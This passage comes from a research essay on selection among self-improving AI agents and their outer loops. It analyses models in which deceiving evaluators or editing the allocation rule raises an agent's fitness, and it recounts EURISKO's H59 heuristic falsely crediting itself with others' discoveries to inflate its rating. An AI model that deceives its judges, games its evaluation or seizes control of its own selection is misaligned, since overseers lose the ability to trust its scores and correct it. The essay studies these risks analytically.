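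This is still survival of the fittest if fitness includes robustness to mutation as well as copying speed, which is how *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* recommends defining it. The fitness of a search criterion is then its growth in copies multiplied by the fraction of copies in which it still works. A criterion that brings 20% more copies but loses its effect in a fifth of them grows by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 per generation while rare. One that brings only 10% more copies but keeps its effect in 98% of them grows by 1.1 × 0.98 ≈ 1.08. If agents edit heavily, selection could therefore favour criteria that are hard to edit away, even if they are no better at finding interesting things. A criterion might be hard to edit away because the code repeats it in several places or because a language model tends to leave its wording alone.

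### Programs on an infinite tree

The fitness landscape picture assumes small mutations that can go in either direction, which lets a population settle around a peak. Harris, citing Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine*, expects evolution among self-designing AIs to be radically different. A program may write a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. The number of programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, so the chance of returning to an earlier one is practically nil.

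Harris arranges the programs in an infinite tree, where each program branches to the successors it might write.

- The design kernel Q gives the probability Qₙₘ that program m, if it writes a successor at all, writes program n. It depends only on how m runs, and humans can't set it.
- The fitness fₘ is the amount of computing resources that humans grant to m's descendants. It may depend on test results or on somebody's opinion of the program. A program that can't produce a successor has a fitness of zero.

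If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, the next generation contains

yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

of program n. Dividing by the total gives each program's share of the population.

A program's own fitness is a poor predictor of how its lineage will do. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from one unit of each, A's lineage grows to 3 units in the first generation and stays there, while B's remains at 1 unit in the first generation and then doubles every generation, overtaking A's in the third.

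| Step | A's lineage | B's lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 512 |

B's lineage is the larger one from the third step on. The lineage exponent measures this long-run growth per generation. If Zₙ(s) is the size of program n's lineage after s steps, the exponent is the limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s grows. It equals the geometric mean, over generations, of the lineage's average fitness. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2. (The limit doesn't always exist. If a lineage alternates between fitness 1 and fitness 2 for periods that lengthen fast enough, the running mean never settles, and Harris uses upper and lower limits.)

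A child's exponent can't exceed its parent's, because the parent's lineage includes everything the child's lineage will produce. If all the exponents exist, any branch of the tree whose exponent is below the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share.

Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program is equally likely to write a fitter successor or a less fit one. The size of the step up or down in fitness halves with each generation. The original program has fitness 1, and no descendant reaches 2. A lineage's exponent is the highest fitness that its members can approach. A program produced by a step up and then a step down has fitness 1.25, which is higher than the original's, but its descendants can't get past 1.5. Its lineage dies out in the long run, as does every lineage that has taken a step down.

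Some engineers already try to estimate something similar. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, a self-improving system that evaluates an agent by the quality of its future lineage instead of by the agent's own score. Without such an estimate, selection does not account for the descendants a program could have. If humans give an unpromising program no resources, its exponent is zero, however good its descendants would have been. This is the stepping-stone problem again, since selection can favor a program whose benefits come later only if it gets enough resources to have descendants.

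### Fitness need not rise

Harris first shows that fitness need not increase over time. If each program writes exactly one possible successor, the tree of programs has no branches and the whole population moves along a single line. Fitness along this line can follow any sequence, including one that falls towards zero. All programs alive at a given time are the same, so the variance in fitness is zero. In the Price equation, the selection term is therefore zero and all the change comes from transmission.

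Harris points out that nothing in the model prevents a capable program from writing worse successors, and that a temporary decline might be necessary for later success. Guaranteeing that fitness rises requires a further assumption about the successors that programs write.

One candidate condition is η-preservation, which requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η of writing a successor no less fit than itself. One way to meet it is to have each program propose itself as a possible successor. Let f* be the least upper bound on reachable fitness. Under η-preservation, the long-run geometric mean of fitness is at least η × f*. If η is 10%, this lower bound is a tenth of f*, and average fitness may oscillate forever.

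The stronger assumption, η-locking, is that every program has at least probability η of writing a *locked* copy of itself, which has the same fitness and writes only further locked copies. If η-locking holds and reachable fitness is bounded, average fitness converges to f*, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to f*.

The proof compares the growth of two groups, using a threshold a just below f*. The first group is the locked copies of programs with fitness above a. Some reachable program has fitness above a, so its locked copies multiply by more than a in each generation. The rest of the population multiplies by at most a. Programs with fitness a or less cannot exceed this rate. An unlocked program with fitness above a loses at least a fraction η of its offspring to the locked group, so it adds at most (1 − η)f* to the rest, which is less than a if a is close enough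 to f*. The locked group's share of the population therefore approaches one, and the argument works for thresholds arbitrarily close to f*.

Fitness must be bounded. If it can grow without limit, a new program may be so fit that its children far outnumber all earlier locked copies, even though most of those children are useless. With η at 1%, programs of zero fitness could repeatedly make up nearly 99% of the population, even as average fitness climbs to arbitrarily high levels. Harris leaves open whether the average can also keep falling back. A test scored from 0 to 100% avoids the problem if resources are allocated directly by score.

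### What happens to an open-ended search

Under the same two conditions, the locked programs, which only copy themselves, take over the entire population, so fitness reaches its maximum while the share of programs designing anything new goes to zero. A search that is supposed to keep producing new things has then failed, even though it looks successful on the measure used to allocate resources.

In another of Harris's examples, locked copies take over the population without the search settling on one design. The programs in a main line have fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. A fraction η of each program's offspring are locked copies of it, and the rest have the next design in the line. Locked copies of a later, slightly fitter design eventually displace those of any earlier one, so the population descends from programs ever further along the main line.

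With η at 1% in this example, after 2,000 generations more than half the population consists of copies of designs at least 1,500 generations old, and only about one program in three million is the new design on the main line. The line survives in Harris's model because the model allows arbitrarily small fractions of a program. In a real population of a million agents, the line would probably have died out by chance by then, leaving nothing to produce new designs.

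Whether this threatens a system depends on locking, which is a strong requirement. Keeping a parent available in an archive doesn't lock it, because the parent can still write something new on its turn. Locking could arise through free revision if an agent changed its criterion to count exact copies of itself as the most interesting results. If every agent had some minimum chance of making this change, changed agents never changed back, and copies received the same resources as their originals, η-locking would hold. This is an inference, and the last condition could easily fail, since an outer loop that rejects duplicates would give the copies no resources.

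Harris also models the stated objective of the people running the process as a program's utility, which is random but has an average μ(f) for programs of fitness f. If the two conditions hold and μ is continuous and bounded, expected utility converges to μ(f*), the average utility of programs with maximum fitness. This need not be the highest value of μ. If utility rises with fitness up to a point and then falls, as it might when programs learn to exploit a test, the population will settle past the best point. The theorem doesn't apply if a single bad program can do unlimited harm, because even a tiny remaining share of such programs can dominate expected utility.

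### Deception as a part of fitness

Harris applies the convergence result to a case in which programs gain resources by deceiving the people who judge them. Each program has a capability component and a deception component, and its fitness is the sum of what the two contribute:

f = f_C + f_D

Successors inherit and change the capability component f_C and the deception component f_D independently, so a program's deceptiveness does not affect how likely it is to write a capable successor. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, the averages of f_C and f_D both converge to their reachable maximums.

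Total fitness converges to its maximum, which requires the highest contribution from both capability and deception, so each contribution must also converge to its maximum. This holds even if deception contributes little. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 1, then at full capability honest programs multiply by 10 per generation and the most deceptive ones by 11. Over 50 generations, a lineage with this 10% advantage grows about 117 times as much as the other.

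This result depends mostly on the assumption that capability and deception are independent. If deceiving people took computing time or code that a program needed for its work, the program might not be able to reach maximum capability and maximum deception together. Selection would then favour the mixture with the highest total, which could include little or no deception. The result also assumes that evaluators never learn, since f_D is fixed, whereas real evaluators may come to recognise a trick. Harris provisionally concludes that resources should depend on objective tests instead of human judgement, although programs may exploit those tests as well.

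### When the judge and reproduction disagree

In Harris's model, a program's fitness is the resources its descendants get, and the search has no separate evaluator that could rank programs differently. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) separates fitness from evaluation. Its agents try out variants of their own behaviour, an evaluator picks the best one, and the agents pass it on. The environment determines which agents reproduce, and it may favour different behaviour from the evaluator.

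As in *Alignment by Socialization*, the environment rewards one of two actions in each generation, and a lineage grows fastest if its members choose each action as often as the environment rewards it. Lo and Zhao start with an environment that rewards the first action 40% of the time, then switch it permanently to 60%. One agent in 10,000 is already suited to the new environment. Selection alone needs about 145 generations to recover 99% of the lost growth. Recovery takes 22 generations if agents also learn and pass on what they learn, and about 6 if they test one self-made variant per generation as well.

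Now suppose the evaluator wrongly aims at 55%. The searching agents approach 55% just as quickly as they would have approached the right value, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Meanwhile, the lineage that was right from the start slowly outgrows them. Its advantage in log growth is

0.6 · ln(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.005

per generation. At that rate, a lineage that begins at one in 10,000 needs roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

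If the evaluator stands for an agent's own interestingness criterion, the model supports the claim that persistence eventually overrides that criterion, but for hundreds of generations an observer would see agents doing what the criterion rewards. Lo and Zhao leave out mutation, so selection can correct the evaluator's error only if some lineage already behaves correctly and ignores the evaluator at the start. Smaller errors take longer to correct, and few projects will run for 1,800 generations.

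### If programs could edit their own fitness

Harris lists several simplifications. Programs don't communicate, form coalitions, combine their code or adapt their designs to what the rest of the population is doing. Lineages compete for shares, but no lineage affects another's fitness. Humans set f, which doesn't change.

The last of these assumptions may weaken before the others. Most self-improving coding agents today use task results to choose which changes to keep, a method that *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) calls evaluate-and-select. Testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N runs, and repeated testing on the same tasks encourages agents to specialise in them. The paper therefore examines whether coding agents can decide which changes to keep without such tests. An agent that decides this has some control over f.

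Humans can also lose influence over f without any program editing it or wanting independence. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI lineages that occasionally suffer a failure affecting all their members, after which humans restore some of them. Helping humans reduces an AI's reproduction in normal times but makes restoration more likely. Suppose failures strike in 2% of generations, helping reduces reproduction by 4%, and humans restore only helpful AIs. Selection then favours lineages that help half the time. If humans can't always tell which AIs were helpful, they must be right at least about 75% of the time for any helping to survive. Even with perfect judgement, helping disappears once the lineages' capacity to restore themselves reaches about 51% of what humans provide.

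Harris doesn't cover programs that edit f, so what follows is inference. An edit that grants one lineage more computing time usually leaves less for the others, so a program's fitness would depend on which other programs were running. Its lineage exponent would then depend on those programs too, not only on the program and its possible descendants, and the theorems about takeover would no longer apply. Cycles like those between parasites and hosts in Tierra would become possible.

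The archive in which agents judge one another's children already has this feature. We can treat the probability of admission there as fitness, which is (1 + q)/2 for the self-favouring lineage, where q is its share of the population, and ½ for the rest. If each generation replaces the last, a lineage that starts at 1% takes more than 100 generations to reach half the population and about eight more to reach 99%. Average fitness doubles from 0.5 to 1, but only because the judges have changed. No agent has become better at anything, though Fisher would have read the rise as adaptation.

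Harris's argument about deception would partly apply to programs that influence the allocation rule, if f_D is replaced with the resources a program gains through that influence. If the influence adds to fitness, varies independently of capability and leaves other programs' fitness unchanged, and if the other conditions hold, selection maximises it too. The independence is doubtful, because changing an allocation rule probably takes much the same skills as writing good code. If so, selecting for capability would also produce programs better able to change f.

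The Price equation would still hold because it is an identity. At each step, we could use it to divide the change in a criterion's share into selection and transmission. But we could no longer name in advance a fixed maximum that the population approaches, because f would depend on edits that no program had yet made.

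## How archives and copying rules decide which agents continue

Harris's model takes each program's fitness as given. In existing systems, fitness comes from a few lines of code in the outer loop. Those lines determine whether the loop stores an agent, how often it picks the agent as a parent and how much computing time the agent gets.

### Getting into the archive

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues set a low bar for entering the archive. A child agent must complete ten coding tasks that check whether it can still edit code. The loop keeps every agent that passes and never deletes it. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, 51.3% of children passed. The tasks test only for the ability to write another agent, so a child that scores worse than its parent is admitted under the same rule as one that scores better.

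*Hyperagents* sets a similarly low bar for entry to the archive, since Zhang and colleagues keep every child agent that compiles. The first agent in their main experiment scored zero on one of its two tasks, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, because its answers were in the wrong format. A minimum score on that task would have excluded this agent, from which all the others descend.

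Selection depends little on storage. An archived agent's file is safe, but it has no effect on the search until the loop runs it again. Functional agents differ mainly in how often the loop copies them.

### Choosing parents

In both systems, the chance that agent i becomes the next parent is proportional to a weight:

wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(αᵢ − α_mid))) · 1/(1 + nᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the agent's test score between 0 and 1, α_mid is a midpoint, nᵢ is the number of working children the agent already has, and λ is 10. The first factor rises from near 0 to near 1 as the score passes the midpoint. The second falls to a half after one working child, a third after two, and so on. An agent's chance of being selected is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

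In *Hyperagents*, the midpoint is the average of the three best scores in the archive. For an archive of three agents with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, it is 0.467.

| Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.158 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.291 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.159 | 26% |

The best agent has the same chance of being chosen as a parent as the worst, because it already has four children. The original Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed midpoint of 0.5, which would make the chances 28%, 49% and 23%.

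The choice of midpoint matters more as scores rise. With the midpoint at 0.5, an agent scoring 0.9 has a first factor only 3% larger than one scoring 0.8, so the rule hardly distinguishes them. With the midpoint at 0.85, the first factor is 65% larger. The moving midpoint keeps the rule sensitive to differences between high scores, but it also lowers an agent's weight when others improve, even if its own score stays the same. This departs from Harris's assumption that no lineage affects another's fitness.

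The second factor weakens selection for high scores. Suppose one agent's first factor is twice another's, both stay in the archive for a long time, and their children work equally often. The better agent gets twice as many turns at first, but each working child lowers its parent's weight, so the formula implies that in the long run the better agent has only about 1.4 times as many working children (the square root of 2). Failed children don't count towards n, so an agent whose children never work keeps its full weight and goes on getting turns.

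The original rule also prevents any agent with a perfect score from becoming a parent, presumably because it has no failures left to learn from. Such an agent could produce no more offspring, so its fitness, as biologists measure it, would be zero from then on. This never happened on SWE-bench, where the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, and *Hyperagents* drops the exclusion.

Zhang and colleagues found that the copying rule affected how well the final agents scored. Their usual rule reached 50.0% on SWE-bench and 38.0% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. Always choosing the best agent as the parent reached 39.7% and 30.0%. Keeping no archive and always modifying the latest working agent reached 23.0% and 14.0%, compared with the starting agent's 20.0% and 14.0%. The best SWE-bench agent's line of descent includes two agents that scored lower than their parents. A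 rule that always chose the top scorer would never have picked either of them, because their higher-scoring parents stayed in the archive.

### The fixed boundary

In the main experiments, hyperagents could rewrite both their task-solving part and their modifying part, within these limits:

- **Agents could edit** their prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling and control flow, the way they extract answers from the model's output, and the number and organisation of their calls to the language model.
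- **Agents could not edit** the evaluator, the task data, the language model itself, the total number of iterations or the rule for choosing parents.

Zhang and colleagues say they keep some parts of the system fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. They write that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary", such as its hardware, execution environment and objective. They see their design as moving this boundary outward and hope to move it further in later work, eventually as far as the hardware.

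The boundary in the list is less strict for computing time. The outer loop limits the number of turns, but an agent can make more or fewer model calls within a turn, up to a time limit. It could therefore get more running time by editing its own code, even if its number of children stayed the same.

Inside the boundary, agents also set aims for their successors. In one run, the agents recorded in their stored notes that the latest version accepted 94% of papers and judged only 52% correctly. They then added a target for the next version to read and follow, which was to reject 55–65% of papers. A fixed test still scored the result, so the agents were not entirely free to revise their aims.

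A transfer experiment shows that the part of an agent that writes modifications can greatly affect how well its descendants perform. Zhang and colleagues took agents from runs on paper review and robot training and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. They held each agent's modifying part fixed and let it write new versions of the task-solving part for 50 iterations. With the original modifying part, the median gain in test score was zero. With a modifying part from the earlier runs, it was 0.620, even though the task-solving part started from scratch. Transferring both parts gave 0.630, and transferring only the task-solving part gave 0.100.

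This is better evidence than the context-limit goals for the argument's second premise, that an agent's criterion affects what its descendants get. The modifying part passes from parent to child and influences the descendants' scores, which help determine which agents reproduce. However, the experimenters deliberately chose agents whose descendants had done well, so the result shows that large heritable differences can occur, but not how often. The modifying part also contains much besides a criterion, such as memory and tools for analysing results.

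### When agents write the selection rule

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite parent selection too. The first agent picked parents at random, and the search then went like this:

1. The newest agent in the archive applies its own rule to pick parents from the whole archive.
2. Each parent writes a child, possibly with a different selection rule.
3. The outer loop scores the child and archives it if it compiles.
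4. The newest child's rule picks the next parents.

The evaluator stayed fixed, but this procedure does not require the selection rule to use the scores. A new rule takes effect as soon as its carrier compiles, so this system comes closest of all of them to allowing free revision of a selection rule.

The experimenters ran each of three methods five times and averaged the test scores for paper review and robot training. The starting agent scored 0.030. Random selection throughout reached 0.428, the editable rule 0.491 and the handcrafted rule 0.532. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the editable rule (0.387 to 0.512) lies within the interval for the handcrafted one (0.384 to 0.586). Five runs are too few to tell whether agents can match a rule that people designed carefully.

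What the agents wrote is more informative than how well it worked. Within the first few iterations of every run, they replaced random selection with versions of a well-known method called Upper Confidence Bound, which adds a bonus for having few children to an agent's score:

score + c · √(ln(total children + 1) / (children + 1))

The parameter c sets how much the search explores. Later rules added bonuses for diversity and recency, and some increased c when the scores stopped varying. Every rule Zhang and colleagues describe uses the scores.

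The procedure made it easy for a rule to persist by picking agents that carried it. A child inherits its rule from the parent that wrote it, not from the agent that picked the parent, so a rule that picks the best agent in the archive may hand control to an agent with a different rule. If an agent's rule was always to pick the newest agent, it would pick itself, its child would become the newest agent, and the child would do the same. The lineage would stay in control until an edit changed the rule, which would take about 20 children if such an edit occurred in one child out of 20.

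In the earlier example of an archive whose members judge each other's children, a lineage with a 1% share had almost no advantage. Here a single agent would be enough. If differential persistence were the main influence on these rules, selfish ones should have done well once they appeared. (The recency bonus may lean slightly in this direction, if it favours newly made agents, but it is also an ordinary way to keep a search from going stale.)

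Selection is a poor explanation for the rules the agents did write. A few iterations leave little time for some rules to displace others. A score-based rule also doesn't directly help the agent that carries it, because the tests measure how well the agent judges papers and trains robots, while the rule only affects which agents become parents. The rule could spread if a high-scoring agent happened to carry it, but so could any other rule.

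The more likely explanation is the training of the underlying language model, although this is an inference. Upper Confidence Bound is a standard textbook method, so a model trained on descriptions of it would naturally propose it when asked to improve a search. The same unchanged model did the editing in every run, which would explain why the results were similar across runs. In the Price equation's terms, the shift came from transmission, because parents without a score-based rule produced children that had one.

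Researchers could test this by asking the same model to rewrite the first agent many times, with no archive or later generations, and counting how many of the new rules use scores. If most do, selection isn't needed to explain the result. Longer runs would show whether selfish rules eventually appear and whether the model's edits remove them before they take over. The results so far suggest that a selection rule can stay close to its designers' purpose without a fixed test of the rule itself, as long as the model writing it tends to produce rules that serve that purpose.

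### Judging an agent by its descendants

A high score isn't a reliable sign that an agent will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore base parent selection on a whole clade, meaning an agent together with all its descendants. Their estimate of an agent's promise is the share of tests that its clade has passed:

passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

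Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 5 of 20, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 15 of 20. A leads 60% to 40% on the agents' own scores, but B leads 63% to 37% on the clade measure, which pools each agent's results with those of its descendants.

The outer loop chooses each parent by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random success rate that is plausible given the clade's results, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent, even if another agent has a higher estimate. Early in a run, any success rate is equally plausible for a new agent with no test results, so it has a 37% chance of drawing above 63%. When only a tenth of the budget remains, the loop makes the draws much less variable, and that chance falls to about 12%. Lineages with little evidence therefore have most of their opportunities early in the run.

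Testing follows a similar rule, based on each agent's own results. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a batch of tests, however badly it does on the first ones. The Huxley–Gödel Machine assigns tests one at a time, mostly to agents that have done well so far. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests. An agent that keeps failing soon stops getting computing time, although it stays in the tree.

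Wang and colleagues used finished search trees to check how well different estimates matched the best score among an agent's descendants. They removed the branch containing that best descendant before calculating their own clade measure, so that it wouldn't have an unfair advantage. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for the clade measure and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure when estimates based on more tests counted for more. The difference was smaller when every estimate counted equally, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.41. On Polyglot, the clade measure was clearly better with either weighting.

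The final agents differed less, by two of the 60 tasks. From a starting score of 40%, the clade-based search reached 56.7% after 800 tests and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%. The clade-based search also used less allocated processor time, 517 hours against 1,231, partly because it could create and test agents in parallel.

Harris's lineage exponent measures how fast a lineage grows, whereas the clade measure is an average of test results. A lineage raises its estimate by having members that pass more tests, not simply by having more members. The designers' tests therefore still determine the search, over a longer horizon. If agents could rewrite the tests used in the clade measure, a change that made tests easier for one lineage would raise its estimate and those of all its ancestors, giving them more turns.

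*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps this way of choosing parents but lets agents learn from other lineages. If two agents from different lineages have attempted the same task and at least one failed, the outer loop can show a failing agent the other's record and have it adapt whatever worked. No code passes directly between them. The child belongs to the lineage of the agent that did the adapting, so a useful technique can spread without its original lineage gaining any descendants. A search criterion could spread the same way, in which case counting an agent's children would underestimate how far its criterion had spread.

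### Lines with one successor

Two recent systems don't use scores during the search. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) starts two lineages from the same agent. In each generation, the latest agent in a lineage reads records of the previous round of edits and rewrites a copy of itself, which then takes over. The search procedure has no step for rejecting a successor. The archive keeps every agent for later testing, but only the latest in each lineage continues.

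The designers still give each lineage a direction. One looks for limitations in its abilities and builds tools to overcome them, and the other works on changing its approach when something fails. The agents can edit their entire repository, but the loop that connects them to the language model and the limits on output and computing budget are outside it.

Since every agent has exactly one successor, no variant can leave more descendants than another. This is close to Harris's tree without branches, where all change comes from editing. After ten generations, the average score of the two lineages was still above the starting agent's in all six combinations of model family and benchmark. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where one agent rose from 43.8% to 55.1%. One of the twelve individual results fell, from 68.3% to 66.7%.

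Yang and colleagues also ran two searches that used test scores. One revised the latest agent, and the other chose parents from an archive. With DeepSeek V4 models, the two SelfSearch agents each solved 87.3% of 110 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 81.8% and 86.4% for the score-based searches. With GPT-5.6 models, the SelfSearch agents solved 78.2% and 75.5%, compared with 77.3% and 76.4%. Some of these gaps are only one or two tasks. Scores appear to have added little here, and SelfSearch cost less to run than either score-based search.

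This contrasts with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which made almost no progress when it always modified the latest agent. That is probably because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only 32.5% of the children in that version could still edit code. A model that is better at editing code leaves fewer failures for the outer loop to remove. The two studies also differ in the instructions and records they give agents, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if it holds, the content of self-improving agents will depend more on what their language models tend to write and less on which agents the outer loop copies, at least over a few generations.

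The two lineages also seem to have borrowed from each other. With the GPT models, one lineage introduced a tool for replacing exact text in its first generation, and the same tool appeared in the other lineage in the second. A way of viewing selected lines of a file appears to have spread in the same direction a generation later. Agents in either lineage can read the latest records from both, so an idea can spread without a high score or many descendants, as long as the next agent sees it in a record and finds it worth copying.

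In *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), agents can retrain the language model as well as edit the code around it, and in one setting they choose what to improve. A fixed program called the Host Controller accepts an update if it is valid and runs. It measures capability separately and doesn't use the results to decide what to accept. Each accepted system then carries out the next round, for up to ten rounds of three hours each.

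The agents were instructed to improve their capabilities without losing existing ones and to gather their own evidence of progress. The table gives scores for two runs in which the direction was open. The agent improved itself in one run, and a separate coding agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol made the changes in the other.

| | Starting agent | Improved by itself | Improved by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
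| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 65.2% | 73.2% | 60.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 53.3% | 56.7% | 36.7% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 12.4% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 82.0% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Accepted updates | – | 1 | 10 |
| Hours used | – | 28.95 | 1.27 |

The self-improving agent got better on two benchmarks and worse on two. The Host Controller accepted all ten of GPT-5.6 Sol's updates, which together left the system worse on all four benchmarks. These are single runs, and the mathematics test has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little. The results still show that updates can pass a check that they run without improving the system.

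The last two rows also show why the definition of fitness matters. The second line had ten times as many successors as the first, but the first ran for almost 23 times as long. This is because every accepted update ends the current round, so a system that submits quickly uses up its ten rounds in little time. A criterion that favoured quick changes would look successful if fitness were measured by number of successors, but unsuccessful if it were measured by running time.

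An agent in *RSI-Env* can also end its own run. If it finds no further improvement that it considers justified, it is instructed to record that conclusion and return a completion message. An easily satisfied agent may therefore stop early, much as Menezes's puzzle program stops after giving itself an infinite score. If many agents ran side by side, those harder to satisfy would tend to last longer, up to the 30-hour limit, whether or not their changes were good.

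### What each outer loop checks

| System | What an agent needs to continue | Who writes the next agent |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | It runs and can still edit code | A random draw favouring high scores and few children |
| *Hyperagents*, main experiments | It compiles | The same kind of draw, with a moving midpoint |
| *Hyperagents*, editable selection | It compiles | Whichever agents the newest agent's rule picks |
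| Huxley–Gödel Machine | A parent has added it to the tree | A random draw favouring clades that pass tests |
| *SelfSearch* | Its predecessor has finished editing | The latest agent in each lineage |
| *RSI-Env*, self-improving runs | The update is valid and runs | The latest accepted agent |

None of the entry checks tests what an agent is trying to achieve, so an agent could change its criterion completely and still pass if its code worked. Any stricter test comes later, when the outer loop uses scores to distribute turns.

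The argument about persistence requires that agents can freely revise their criteria and that they compete to continue. *RSI-Env* nearly meets the first condition when it leaves the direction open, but each run has only one line, so there is no competition. Agents do compete in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the main *Hyperagents* runs and the Huxley–Gödel Machine, though the designers' tests largely decide which ones continue. The experiment with editable parent selection comes closest to meeting both conditions, but its agents kept using the designers' scores. A more direct test would run many *RSI-Env* lines on a shared computing budget, let the agents decide how to divide it, and record which of their criteria were still in use at the end.

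## Programs that rewrote or evaded the measures judging them

Until someone runs such a test, the nearest evidence comes from programs that evaded their own evaluation. Researchers have reported these programs for more than forty years. We can't tell from a high score whether a program found a loophole in its evaluation or altered the evaluation. To find out, we need to know what the program could change and which variants lasted.

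### EURISKO and the heuristic that credited itself

In the mid-1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using fixed heuristics, or rules of thumb. It rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers, but the journalist George Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of good concepts among its discoveries fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for numbers, which AM had moved on to. He therefore designed AM's successor, EURISKO, to let heuristics examine, change and create other heuristics.

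EURISKO stored every concept and heuristic as a record with labelled slots, some of which handled credit (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*). MyCreator named the person or heuristic that had made the record. Worth rated the usefulness of what the record described, from 0 to 1,000, and MyWorth rated how useful the record had been to the program. For example, when EURISKO designed fleets for a war game, simulated battles gradually lowered the energy gun's Worth to 100, because ships could carry enough armour to resist it. Its MyWorth fell only from 500 to 400, after the program had spent time comparing it with other weapons with little benefit.

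A heuristic's Worth also affected how much it ran. When several heuristics could help with a task, EURISKO preferred the one with the higher Worth, other things being equal. An operator that had often worked could also gain something like offspring, because one heuristic recommended making more general versions of it.

This produced at least one sensible revision of the program's standards. EURISKO tried to generalise a heuristic called H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in the condition that decided when it might be relevant. The new version flagged itself as potentially relevant much more often but was truly relevant no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, one of which banned replacing "and" with "or" in such conditions. It followed each new heuristic only with some probability and recorded how well each performed. It eventually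 kept the ban and a variant of one of the others.

The method depended on accurate records, and H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, corrupted them. H59 quickly reached a Worth of 999, and at first Lenat couldn't work out what it was doing so well. Close monitoring showed that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In Johnson's account, which is almost the same, H59 looked for the new concepts with the highest Worth and put its name in their MyCreator slots, without doing anything useful.

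Lenat doesn't give the formula for crediting heuristics for their discoveries, but a simple hypothetical one shows why the trick would work. Suppose a heuristic's Worth is the average worth of everything that lists it as a discoverer. A heuristic that makes two concepts worth 900 and eight worth 300, and is listed as a discoverer of only those ten, gets 420. A heuristic that makes nothing but adds its name to only the two best gets 900, because the eight weaker concepts don't lower its average.

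EURISKO could revise almost every part of itself, including the code that controlled the order of its work. Lenat reports that the program's attempts to change that control code always caused bugs. He also found it unusually hard to stop heuristics from exploiting the rating system as H59 had, because they had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually created a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system couldn't modify.

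EURISKO also could not change Lenat's own judgement. After every twelve hours or so of machine time, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. EURISKO spent 1,300 hours on the war game, so at that rate he would have reviewed it about a hundred times. H59 could keep its high rating by putting its name on other heuristics' discoveries, but to last for long it also had to survive Lenat's reviews.

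The evidence for H59 comes from Lenat's paper and from Johnson, who interviewed him. For decades, outsiders couldn't check the story because Lenat kept the source code private. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding it in a public archive of Stanford files, where it was password-protected until Lenat's death. Another user has since run EURISKO "with almost no changes", so researchers may now be able to check how the credit formula worked and whether rules like H59 appear regularly.

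### EvoAbstract and a fixed list of discoveries

In EURISKO, the heuristics that earned credit could also write the records of which heuristics deserved it. A recent descendant of this research separates earning credit from recording it. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a mathematical theory from a few starting definitions. FERMAT has 13 rules for constructing new definitions and conjectures, and it can send conjectures to an automatic prover. One rule turns "x times z equals y" into "there is a z such that x times z equals y", which is the definition of "x divides y".

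The number of possible constructions grows very quickly, so the program needs a way to decide which ideas to develop. FERMAT uses an interestingness measure, a short piece of Python code that takes an idea and the current theory and returns a number. Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted a program to write this measure, so they created EvoAbstract, which works like this:

1. A language model reads some of the best measures so far and writes new ones.
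2. Each new measure guides 16 separate attempts to build a theory, each lasting up to 60 seconds.
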